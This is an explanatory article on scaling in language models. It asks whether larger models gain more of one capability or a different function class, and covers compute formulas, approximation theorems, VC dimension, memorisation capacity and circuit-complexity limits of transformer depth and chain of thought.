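# Scaling AI models: greater capability or a different function class

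## What grows when a model is scaled, and two ways to describe it

Scaling, in machine learning, means making a neural network and its training larger, with more adjustable numbers in the network, more data to learn from, and more arithmetic spent on learning. From about 2020 it was the main route to better language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Some people describe the larger model as more capable, or more intelligent, much as a bigger engine has more horsepower. Another description is that the larger network can compute things the smaller one cannot, so scaling has moved the model into a different set of functions. People often argue that the second description implies the first.

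### Parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear step to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The weights and some offsets are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. A network's depth is the number of layers it has, and its width is how many numbers a layer handles side by side.

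Almost all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers also contain attention, a mechanism for combining information from different positions in a text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates their parameter count as roughly 12 × layers × width², excluding the tables that convert text into numbers. By that rule, a deep, narrow network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters, and a shallow, wide one with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 has about 1.3 billion.

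A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the true next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true token. A model that always gave the true token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 1/10 would have a loss of 2.3. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that the squat network's loss was within 3% of the tall one's.

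Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. Running one token forward through a network of N parameters takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a backward pass that costs about twice as much, 4N. Over D training tokens that comes to

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares the approximation with an itemised count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The two figures never differ by more than about 10%.

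The formula also shows that a fixed compute budget can train a large model on fewer tokens or a small model on more. Hoffmann and colleagues compared one model of each kind, treating their budgets as equal. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which the formula puts at 5.0 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The claim that bigger models are better is therefore wrong for this pair if "bigger" means more parameters, and it doesn't apply if "bigger" means more compute, since the two budgets were about the same.

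### What "scaling" has referred to

Developers use compute at several stages of a model's life, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the standard division. Pretraining exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts the parameters further, either on selected examples or by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure rewards good outputs. During inference, when the model answers, the parameters don't change. A developer can still use more compute at this stage by letting the model write a chain of thought (intermediate tokens that it can read back before answering) or by generating many attempts and choosing among them.

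The word "scaling" has referred to all of these at different times. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, describes how its meaning shifted from increasing parameters, compute and data to increasing RL, chain-of-thought length and answer-time compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that scaling had meant one particular pretraining recipe, and was reluctant to apply the word to RL. The use of compute has shifted too. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, RL took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The safety report finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and answer-time compute, and less from model size alone.

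Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the distinction matters less than it seems. In an early-2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he listed the inputs he considers important: raw compute, the quantity and breadth of data, training time, an objective that keeps rewarding improvement, and numerical stability. On this view, pretraining and RL follow the same basic recipe.

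The evidence for that is thinner for RL. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that give loss as a function of parameters, data or compute, come from pretraining, and *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* slightly overstates the case in saying that clear ones exist only there. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, researchers fitted a curve to the early part of an RL run and correctly predicted its performance after 100,000 GPU-hours. But they held the model and the training data fixed, and different RL methods levelled off at different levels of performance, so each curve applies only to the recipe it was fitted to.

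Different kinds of scaling can work against each other. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained chess models of 20 million to 680 million parameters and divided the compute between pretraining and RL in various proportions. More RL consistently raised the share of puzzles that a model solved at the first attempt. When any success in 16 attempts counted, RL helped less, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) measures the same conflict in language models by subtracting the gain from extra attempts after post-training from the gain before it. For the largest models, the difference was positive at almost every budget, which means post-training had used up some of the gain that extra attempts would have given. For the smallest models, the difference started out negative. A claim about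 scaling therefore has to specify what grows, what stays fixed, and often how many attempts the model gets.

### More of one quantity

In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave one of the boldest statements of the first description, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If this is literally true, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. The resources Altman names are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, and they do not include parameter count. Amodei similarly describes models advancing from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student and then to the beginnings of PhD-level work, while conceding that the frontier is "a little bit uneven".

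*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure capability. Researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of several sizes on four reasoning tasks with problems of adjustable size. The chance of a correct answer fell exponentially with problem size n, roughly as e^(−n/ν), and they used ν as the measure of capability. In one fit, ν grew as N^0.69, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplied the scale of solvable problems by about 1.61.

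This power law does not contradict Altman's logarithm, because he doesn't specify whether "intelligence" means ν or the logarithm of ν. The logarithm of ν rises linearly with the logarithm of N, but ν itself does not. The experiment also yields a separate ν for each task, and saying that they all measure the same thing is a further claim.

### A different set of functions

The second description uses three terms. The function class of an architecture is the set of input-output functions it can compute under some setting of its parameters. The learned function is the member of that class that a particular training run produces. The reachable functions are the members that a given training procedure and dataset can produce in practice.

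For example, suppose someone records the height of a thrown ball at several moments and fits a curve to the points. The formula a + bt has two parameters, and its function class contains only straight lines. The formula a + bt + ct² has three, and its class contains every parabola as well as every straight line (when c is zero). The ball follows a parabola, so no values of a and b will make the first formula match its path.

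Hoffmann and colleagues treat language models this way in an appendix. All transformers of size N form a restricted set within the much larger set of functions from token sequences to next-token probabilities, and training searches only within the restricted set. Even the best function in that set may predict worse than an ideal predictor, by a gap that depends on N. In the strongest version of the second description, a larger model's class contains functions that no setting of the smaller model's parameters can compute, and some of these functions predict text better. Pretraining and post-training both adjust the parameters, so the model stays inside its class.

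*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that a ninefold increase in parameters reorganised how models represent their reasoning, with very different effects in different domains, and rejects the idea that scaling gives "more of the same". This finding bears only indirectly on function classes, because two networks with different internal representations can compute the same function.

Both descriptions can apply to the same change. The parabola has a measurably lower error than the line and also belongs to a different class, and here the difference in class explains the difference in error. In general, when a larger class contains a smaller one, the lowest loss in the larger class is at most the lowest loss in the smaller. But error can also fall without a change of class, as when someone improves a badly fitted line or trains a model of fixed size on more tokens.

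*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an influential essay on the 2020 language model GPT-3, uses both descriptions. It predicts that networks will become "ever more intelligent" as compute increases, and it also calls GPT-3's advances over its predecessor GPT-2 "qualitatively distinct", above all the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples. It suggests that GPT-2 may have lacked this ability because the network was too small or shallow, or because its training was too short. The first explanation can be a claim about the function class, while the second is about the functions training can reach, so different experiments would be needed to settle them.

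### The argument from size to intelligence

Put together, the two descriptions give an argument with five premises:

1. Architecture and parameter count fix a function class.
2. More parameters enlarge that class.
3. The enlargement explains the lower loss of larger models.
4. Lower loss brings greater capability.
5. Greater capability is more of one thing, intelligence.

A reader can accept part of this argument without accepting all of it. Altman's formula, for instance, does not involve functions and could hold even if the first three premises were false.

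Premise 1 would be false if two networks with the same architecture and parameter count could compute different sets of functions. That happens easily if "architecture" means only "transformer", since networks with the same parameter count can be deep and narrow or shallow and wide. The premise needs to specify depth, width, arithmetic precision, and the number of intermediate tokens the model may write.

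Premise 2 would be false if the added parameters brought no new functions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the textbook case, a network without the nonlinear step. Two of its layers compute

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

and the right-hand side is a single layer with different numbers in it. A hundred such layers hold far more parameters than one and compute nothing that one could not. Real transformers do have nonlinear steps, so this does not refute the premise for them. It does mean that counting parameters is no proof, and that the enlargement has to be shown for each architecture.

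Premise 3 would be false if smaller models could reach the same loss through more or better training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives an exact test for cases where the larger of two models has the lower loss at a given budget. If unlimited data would eventually bring the smaller model's loss below the larger model's loss at that budget, the smaller model was merely undertrained. If the smaller model's loss would stay above that level, only more parameters can close the gap. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher but predicted text better, so knowing which of two real models has the larger function class is not enough to tell which has the lower loss.

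Premise 4 would be false if loss kept falling while performance on the tasks people care about did not improve. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* explains how that could nearly happen. Most internet text is forum chatter, gossip and news, and a model can keep getting better at predicting those for a long time before it improves on rare material such as research mathematics. Difficult mathematical text also often has a lower loss than a rambling personal blog, since it is more predictable to a model that has learned its structure. The essay's prediction is that the link between loss and performance on these tasks will weaken with scale but not vanish, though by its own account it relies largely on a practitioner's intuition. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) raise a different difficulty in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They accept that "error falls as a power law of compute" can be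 refuted, but argue that "new abilities emerge as error falls" cannot, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. A testable version of premise 4 therefore has to name the ability in advance.

Premise 5 would be false if one model were better than another at some things and worse at others, with no principled way to rank the two. The chess experiment provides a small example, since whether RL or further pretraining produces the stronger model can depend on whether the model gets one attempt at a puzzle or sixteen. However, scores on many different benchmarks tend to rise together, and a single statistical variable, called a general factor, can account for much of their variation.

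## The function class of a network of a given size

Premise 2 of that argument, that more parameters enlarge the function class, is a mathematical claim, and testing it takes an exact definition. Fix an architecture: the number of layers, their widths, the nonlinear step, the format in which the computer stores numbers and, for a transformer, the vocabulary, the maximum length of text and the number of intermediate tokens. What remains free is a list θ of N parameters. Each list gives one function f_θ from inputs to outputs, and the function class of the architecture A is

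F(A) = { f_θ : θ in Θ }

where Θ is the set of allowed lists. Theorems usually let Θ contain every list of N real numbers. On a computer each parameter has a fixed number of bits, so Θ is finite, though enormous. Different lists can give the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their weights, changes the list and leaves every output as it was.

### A small network inside a larger one

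Suppose A′ is at least as deep and as wide as A. To prove that F(A) lies inside F(A′), it is enough to take any setting of the smaller network and build a setting of the larger one that computes the same function.

Start with width. A layer of hidden units computes ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where ReLU (the rectified linear unit) is the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Now add more units, with any incoming weights M and offsets m, but with outgoing weights of zero. The output becomes

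ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + ReLU(xM + m) · 0 + b₂

and the middle term vanishes for every x. Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, prove this for the layers of a transformer, and the same zeros let them add attention heads without changing the output.

The proof for depth relies on a transformer layer adding its result to its input, giving x + g(x). If the output weights of g are zero, the layer passes x through unchanged. Plain ReLU networks lack this shortcut, but the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so another ReLU layer can copy them exactly with weights of one and zero. With an S-shaped nonlinearity and no shortcut, a layer can copy its input only approximately.

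Normalisation layers complicate the proof. Most transformers rescale the numbers in a layer to a standard size, and the scale depends on how many numbers there are. In a layer of width two holding 3 and 4, one common method, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square, √(25/2) ≈ 3.54, and gives 0.85 and 1.13. Padding the layer to width four with zeros lowers the root mean square to 2.5, so the same two numbers come out as 1.2 and 1.6. Gesmundo and Maile correct for this by multiplying the layer's learned gains by √(old width / new width), in this case 0.71. Attention needs a similar correction when the vectors it compares gain entries.

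The older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean, which adding zeros would shift. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) proves that copying existing units doesn't generally solve this. For example, extending (1, 2, 3) to (1, 2, 3, 1, 2) moves the mean from 2 to 1.8. Padding with the mean works because (1, 2, 3, 2, 2) has the same mean and total squared deviation as (1, 2, 3), so only the gain needs adjusting. *LEMON* (2023) proves that a lossless expansion exists for transformers with LayerNorm.

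The larger network must also match or exceed the smaller one in everything else, including vocabulary, text length and numerical precision. It must be larger in each dimension separately, so the proof does not rank the two similarly sized transformers described earlier, one with 48 narrow layers and the other with 6 wide ones.

For ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, the larger network's function class contains every function in the smaller one's and some new ones. The graph of a network with w hidden units consists of straight pieces. Each unit can bend the graph at one point, so there are at most w + 1 pieces. A network with w + 1 units can produce w + 2 pieces, which the smaller network cannot do with any parameter setting.

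### Twenty units arranged in two ways

By that count, 20 units in one hidden layer make at most 21 pieces. Stacking the same 20 units in ten layers of two gives a very different result. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this two-unit building block:

h(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2)

As x goes from 0 to 1, h rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like a tent. A second copy of h, applied to the output of the first, traces one whole tent while the first rises and another while it falls, giving two tents and four linear pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, because composing these functions multiplies their numbers of pieces, as *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves in a more general form. Ten layers therefore produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces.

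Both arrangements have 61 parameters, counting weights and offsets. A single hidden layer would need 1,023 units and 3,070 parameters to draw the sawtooth exactly, so premise 1 has to specify the network's shape.

The flat network cannot get close to the sawtooth either. The proof uses the method of Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), which counts how often a function crosses the height of one half. The ten-layer sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1 at 1,025 evenly spaced points. A function with 21 straight pieces crosses one half at most 21 times, so it puts at least 502 of those points on the wrong side, which is hardly better than random guessing.

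This advantage depends on how one measures size. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures the magnitude of the weights instead of the number of units, and by that measure the required size grows exponentially with the number of folds, however deep the network is. The construction also fails if the tents are too low. If each tent is only a sixth as high, composing ten of them produces a single tent about 1/118,000 high, with no extra teeth.

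### What universal approximation theorems say

If every fixed network has limits like these, it may seem odd that textbooks call neural networks universal approximators. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer,

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_mσ(w_m·x + b_m)

where σ is a continuous S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. Take any continuous function f on the unit cube and any tolerance ε > 0. The theorem states that some number of units m, with suitable weights, gives |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point of the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result for a broader family of functions, "provided sufficiently many hidden units are available".

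In the theorem, m is chosen after the function and the tolerance, so it can depend on both. If F_m is the class of networks with m hidden units, the theorem is about the union of F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on. It does not show that any single F_m suffices, and for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks none does, because no F_m can closely approximate a sawtooth with enough teeth. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a model of a given size can compute everything a larger one can.

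The result also doesn't guarantee that the required m is small enough to be practical. Zhao works through a simple construction for approximating, within a tolerance ε, a target whose value changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. For one input, the construction places about ρ/ε grid points along a line and gives each one a unit that switches on there and adds the change in the target since the last point. With d inputs, the same method needs about (ρ/ε)^d cells. For ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 cells for one input and 10 billion for ten inputs. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems "will require astronomical numbers of terms".

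### How fast the error falls with width

Some functions are much cheaper than the grid suggests. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, treats the target f as a sum of waves. Let f̂(ω) be the strength of the wave with frequency ω, and define

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

C_f is the total strength of the waves that make up a function f, with fast waves counting for more. Barron proved that some network with m hidden units approximates f on a ball of radius r with a mean squared error of at most (2rC_f)²/m. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most 2rC_f/√m, so quadrupling the network's width halves this bound.

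The 1/√m factor comes from sampling. A function with finite C_f equals an average over infinitely many possible hidden units. The error from averaging only m of them, drawn at random, shrinks as 1/√m, as sampling error does in an opinion poll.

The exponent in Barron's bound does not depend on the number of inputs, d. This gives networks with adjustable units an advantage over methods that fix their m building blocks in advance and tune only how much of each to use. The worst-case squared error of those methods cannot shrink faster than about (1/m)^(2/d). With 20 inputs, cutting the squared error a hundredfold could take 10²⁰ times as many blocks, compared with 100 times as many units under Barron's bound.

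However, the bound can still depend on the number of inputs, d, through C_f, which grows exponentially with d for some families of functions. For others, Barron finds that it grows no faster than √d or d. C_f also increases with frequency. A wave of ten times the frequency has ten times the C_f, and the bound then requires a hundred times the width to guarantee the same error. The theorem establishes that a good network exists, but Barron knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find one in reasonable time.

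Barron's result makes it harder to separate "more capable" from "a different set of functions". Extra width adds new functions to the class, but for a given target they help by approximating it slightly more closely than the old ones. One would therefore expect error to fall steadily as width increases.

### Counting the labels a class can produce

Another measure of a function class is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Straight lines dividing a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but can't split any set of four points in all sixteen.

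For ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest possible VC dimension d(W, L) satisfies

c · W · L · log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C · W · L · log W

where c and C are constants that do not depend on the network. At a fixed depth, doubling the parameters slightly more than doubles the VC dimension. Doubling the depth while keeping the same number of parameters also roughly doubles it. In terms of the number U of nonlinear units, the corresponding figure is of order W × U. These results describe the best arrangement for a given W and L, so a particular network may fall well short. They also leave out transformers, because attention is not piecewise linear.

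The factor L comes from a technique that Bartlett and colleagues call bit extraction. A single weight can store a column of yes-or-no answers in its binary digits, so that 0.1011 means yes, no, yes, yes. The first layer selects the right weight, and the later layers extract its digits until they reach the one that corresponds to the input, so a network with more layers can extract more digits.

This only works if weights can have arbitrary precision. If each parameter has b bits, a network with W parameters has at most 2^(bW) settings, and each setting gives one function. Labelling n inputs in every possible way takes 2ⁿ different functions, so the VC dimension cannot exceed bW at any depth. With 16-bit parameters, the limit is 16 inputs per parameter.

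### Why most functions lie outside the class

The same counting limits how many functions a model can compute. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, so it has at most 2^(1.6×10¹⁰) settings and can compute at most that many functions. By comparison, there are far more yes-or-no questions about a 34-bit string, which is only as long as two tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072. There are 2³⁴ such strings, about 1.72 × 10¹⁰, and each can have either answer, which makes 2^(2³⁴) possible functions. The model's function class contains at most one in every 2^(1.18 billion) of them.

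Doubling the parameters doubles the exponent to 3.2 × 10¹⁰, which is between 2³⁴ and 2³⁵, so the limit moves from 34 input bits to 35. Increasing the parameters a thousandfold instead moves it to 44. The argument assumes nothing about architecture, so the limit applies to every design.

Most of the functions that the limit excludes are of no interest, though. Almost all of the 2^(2³⁴) functions have no pattern and can't be described by anything shorter than a full lookup table. Functions that people want usually have structure. For example, a ReLU network with 34 hidden units and about 1,200 parameters can compute one of them exactly, namely whether a 34-bit string contains an odd number of ones. The counting argument proves that even large classes leave out nearly all functions, but we can't use it to determine whether any particular useful function is missing.

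### Bits per parameter in trained models

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small transformers store by training them on random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A trained model that assigns a sequence a higher probability than chance could encode it in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised. As the dataset grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, below the ceiling of 16.

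The number of bits stored per parameter varied with the model's shape, from 2.86 to 3.94 at 16-bit precision. Moving to 32-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added bits stored nothing. Morris and colleagues treat their measurements as lower bounds because training may miss parameter values that would store more.

Later measurements confirm that the measured bits per parameter depend on the procedure. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the test by retraining every weight of a 2.2-million-parameter model. They measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model, which stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Adapters on the attention layers stored 2.03 bits per trained parameter, while adapters of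 about the same size (37,000 trained parameters) on the other layers stored 3.06. In a different set-up with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits. For factual knowledge, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits.

Most of these studies found that storage grows roughly in proportion to parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute this and attribute the earlier results to too little training and tuning. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts, repeating each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that learned all of them. Across 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the number of facts a model could hold grew exponentially with its width.

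This parameter count leaves out the table that gives each entity its own list of learned numbers, which grows with the number of facts in the experiments. The other parameters grow only as the square of the logarithm of the number of facts. By the counting argument, so few numbers of fixed precision cannot hold a large set of random facts, so most of the information must be in the table. The result shows how little width a transformer needs to use such a table, but it does not overturn the limit on bits per parameter.

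Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato that also needs careful interpretation. Under this theorem, roughly √N parameters suffice to memorise N facts. A trillion yes-or-no facts would therefore take about a million parameters, but each parameter would have to store about a million bits.

### What the extra room is good for

A larger function class can contain a better function and usually has room for more arbitrary information, but neither by itself makes a trained model more useful. For example, a model just enlarged by Gesmundo and Maile's method has more parameters and a larger function class, but gives exactly the same answers as the original.

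Training can also use a network's capacity to memorise unneeded detail. When Morris and colleagues moved from random tokens to real text, their models first memorised individual passages. Performance on new text began to improve only when the dataset held more information than the model could store. If a dataset fits inside the model, extra capacity can just lead to more memorising. Large language models are usually trained on far more text than they could store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues give as an example could store about 3.6 gigabytes, and its training text took up about 7 terabytes.

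A model's storage and usefulness also don't always change by the same amount. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that cutting the parameters of a 410-million-parameter model to four bits each removed nearly three-quarters of its ability to reproduce training passages word for word, but a little under half of its general capability, measured by how well it predicted text. Tan and colleagues found that an adapter attached to a frozen network of random weights stored at least as many random tokens as one attached to a network that had learned English, once training could adjust the overall scale of the outputs.

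## What width, depth and reasoning steps each add to the function class

Extra width and extra depth both add functions to a transformer's class, but of different kinds. The difference shows when inputs get longer. In the shell game, for example, a player tracks each cup as someone swaps them two at a time. Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources they take. For five cups and a long list of swaps, we can use it to work out how much a model's width, its depth or the number of tokens it writes before answering has to grow when the list doubles in length.

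### Circuits of constant depth

The theory compares transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit takes n bits and passes them through gates, each of which computes a new bit from earlier ones. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, solving a problem at every input length takes a family of circuits, one for each n. Theorists usually require that one simple program can generate the whole family. Otherwise the circuits could contain hard-coded answers to questions that no program can answer.

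*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gives the standard definitions of two classes of problems, AC0 and TC0. Both classes are defined by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input length n grows, and whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. AC0 circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. TC0 circuits use threshold gates, which test whether the number of ones among their inputs passes some value, as in a majority vote. TC0 contains everything in AC0 and provably more, such as deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones.

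A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0. Each layer multiplies, divides and adds numbers of roughly log n bits, which is enough to tell n positions apart. Threshold circuits can do all of this at constant depth, even when adding n numbers. A 32-layer transformer corresponds to 32 such circuits in sequence, so the total depth still doesn't depend on n.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that the network remains in TC0 even if its width grows as any power of n. A wider layer has more numbers to process, but a circuit with more gates can process them in parallel without getting deeper.

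This is compatible with the earlier result that a wider network has a larger function class. At a fixed input length, extra width can still add functions. TC0 is a coarser category that does not distinguish a width of n from a width of n⁵. It separates problems that can be solved with some polynomial width from those that cannot.

### Combining swaps in pairs

The shell game probably lies outside TC0. It belongs to NC1, the class of problems that circuits of depth proportional to log n can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs. It is one of the hardest problems in NC1, in the sense that a constant-depth threshold circuit for it would give one for every other problem in the class. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as is generally conjectured, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can follow an unlimited number of swaps.

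Applying n swaps one after another takes n steps, but combining them in pairs is faster. Two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, and one can work out that rearrangement without knowing what came before it, so all the pairs can be combined at the same time. With eight swaps, the first round of pairing leaves four rearrangements, the second leaves two, and the third leaves one. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, and doubling the list adds only one more.

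The same trick works for every regular language, meaning any yes-or-no question about a string that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer in one pass from left to right. Each symbol changes the machine's state in some way, and these changes combine in pairs just as swaps do. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can carry out the method on strings of length n with

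4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. They also give a looped version, which runs the same eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then nine final ones. One set of weights then works at every length, whereas an earlier construction needed different weights for each.

They prove a similar result for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a network contains a route from one given point to another. Suppose the transformer has already computed which pairs of points have a route of at most four steps between them. Two points have a route of at most eight steps exactly when some midpoint lies within four steps of each. Each round of this check therefore doubles the route length covered, and 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers are enough for n points. The method also needs n³ blank tokens added to the input as workspace, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end.

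### Inputs of limited length

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, which no real model receives. If length is limited, there are finitely many inputs, and a large enough network of constant depth could store all the answers. Showing that a problem is outside TC0 therefore does not show that any particular model fails at any particular length.

Merrill and Sabharwal also use their formulas in reverse, to calculate how large an input a given depth can handle. They find that 32 layers, the depth of some models with about 7 billion parameters, are enough for strings of up to 107 symbols and graphs of up to 128 points. For 80 layers, the depth of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the limits are about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points.

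The string figures leave out the rounding in the formula. With rounding they are 64 and 262,144, which makes little difference. The graph figures are less realistic because they include only layers, not blank tokens. A graph of 128 points takes 2.1 million blank tokens, and one of 2.1 billion points would take about 10²⁸.

These numbers are guaranteed minimums, since they come from one construction that is known to work. A cleverer arrangement of the same layers might go further. The theory doesn't rule out an 80-layer transformer following a few thousand swaps, and a parameter setting that does so exists. At realistic lengths, the theory gives an estimate of how the required model size grows.

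Merrill and Sabharwal tested that estimate by training transformers on a version of the shell game. The inputs were sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects, and at every position the model had to give the combined effect so far. In one series of models they kept the width at 512 and varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers. In another they kept 6 layers and varied the width from 128 to 1,024. For each shape they took the best training run and recorded the greatest length n at which it was still at least 95% accurate. Two formulas fit the results well:

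layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

n = 7.2 × log₂(width) − 41.7

Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the proof. Doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements.

For this task, the parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a model can do. A network with 24 layers and a width of 512 has about 75 million parameters by the rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues, the same as one with 6 layers and a width of 1,024. The fitted formulas predict that the deeper network can follow about 310 rearrangements and the wider one about 30. If the width formula held far beyond the four widths tested, a six-layer network would need a width of several hundred trillion to match the deeper one.

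The experiment also confirms that networks can exceed the proof's guarantees. For 24 layers, the formula from the proof guarantees only 16 symbols, and the trained networks handled many more. But the experiment tests only the parameter settings that training found, and better ones may exist for the six-layer networks.

### Writing intermediate tokens

A model can also take more steps without adding layers. Each time it writes a token and reads it back, the computation goes through the whole network again. In the shell game, the model could write down the position of every cup after each swap. Each step then involves only one swap, which a small network can handle however many swaps there are.

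With a chain of thought whose length can grow as a power of n, transformers can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. London and Kanade cite this as an established result. A transformer that has to answer at once can solve only problems in TC0. The same weights can therefore solve a problem with a chain of thought that they can't solve without one, so the function class depends on how people run the model as well as on how they built it.

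Short chains don't have this effect. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer writing a number of tokens proportional to log n remains in TC0, so the number of steps must grow faster than log n to get beyond it. One can see why by counting. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the chain has c × log₂ n of them, the number of possible chains is

V^(c × log₂ n) = n^(c × log₂ V)

which is a fixed power of n. A circuit of constant depth can check all of these chains side by side and pick out the one that the model would have written.

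By contrast, log n extra layers are enough for graph connectivity. The difference is that a layer carries forward more information than a written token. A layer passes on a long list of numbers at every position in the text, while a token passes on only one choice from the vocabulary.

Many short chains cannot replace a long one either. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the model sees a graph with two separate parts and must decide which of two endpoints is connected to a starting point. One chain of polynomial length can solve the problem, but if a standard conjecture about TC0 is true, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than guessing as the graph grows. This is because a constant-depth threshold circuit could compute both the short chains and the vote.

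A simplified model, in which each reasoning step looks up the neighbours of one point, gives more precise figures. When the graph consists of two separate paths of length L, L − 1 lookups always give the right answer. With (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, the chance of success is exactly one half, so voting over many chains does not help. Real chains of thought need not work by lookups, but experiments on a related family of graphs showed a similar pattern. For both a small transformer trained on the task and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, there was a range of lengths where making the chains slightly shorter meant that many more were needed to compensate. One long chain can therefore solve problems that many short chains using the same inference compute cannot.

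### Blank tokens and numerical precision

Developers sometimes add filler tokens such as "..." to a model's input, similar to the blank tokens in the connectivity proof, and this can improve the model's answers. The model processes all the filler tokens at once, so they allow more parallel computation but add no sequential steps.

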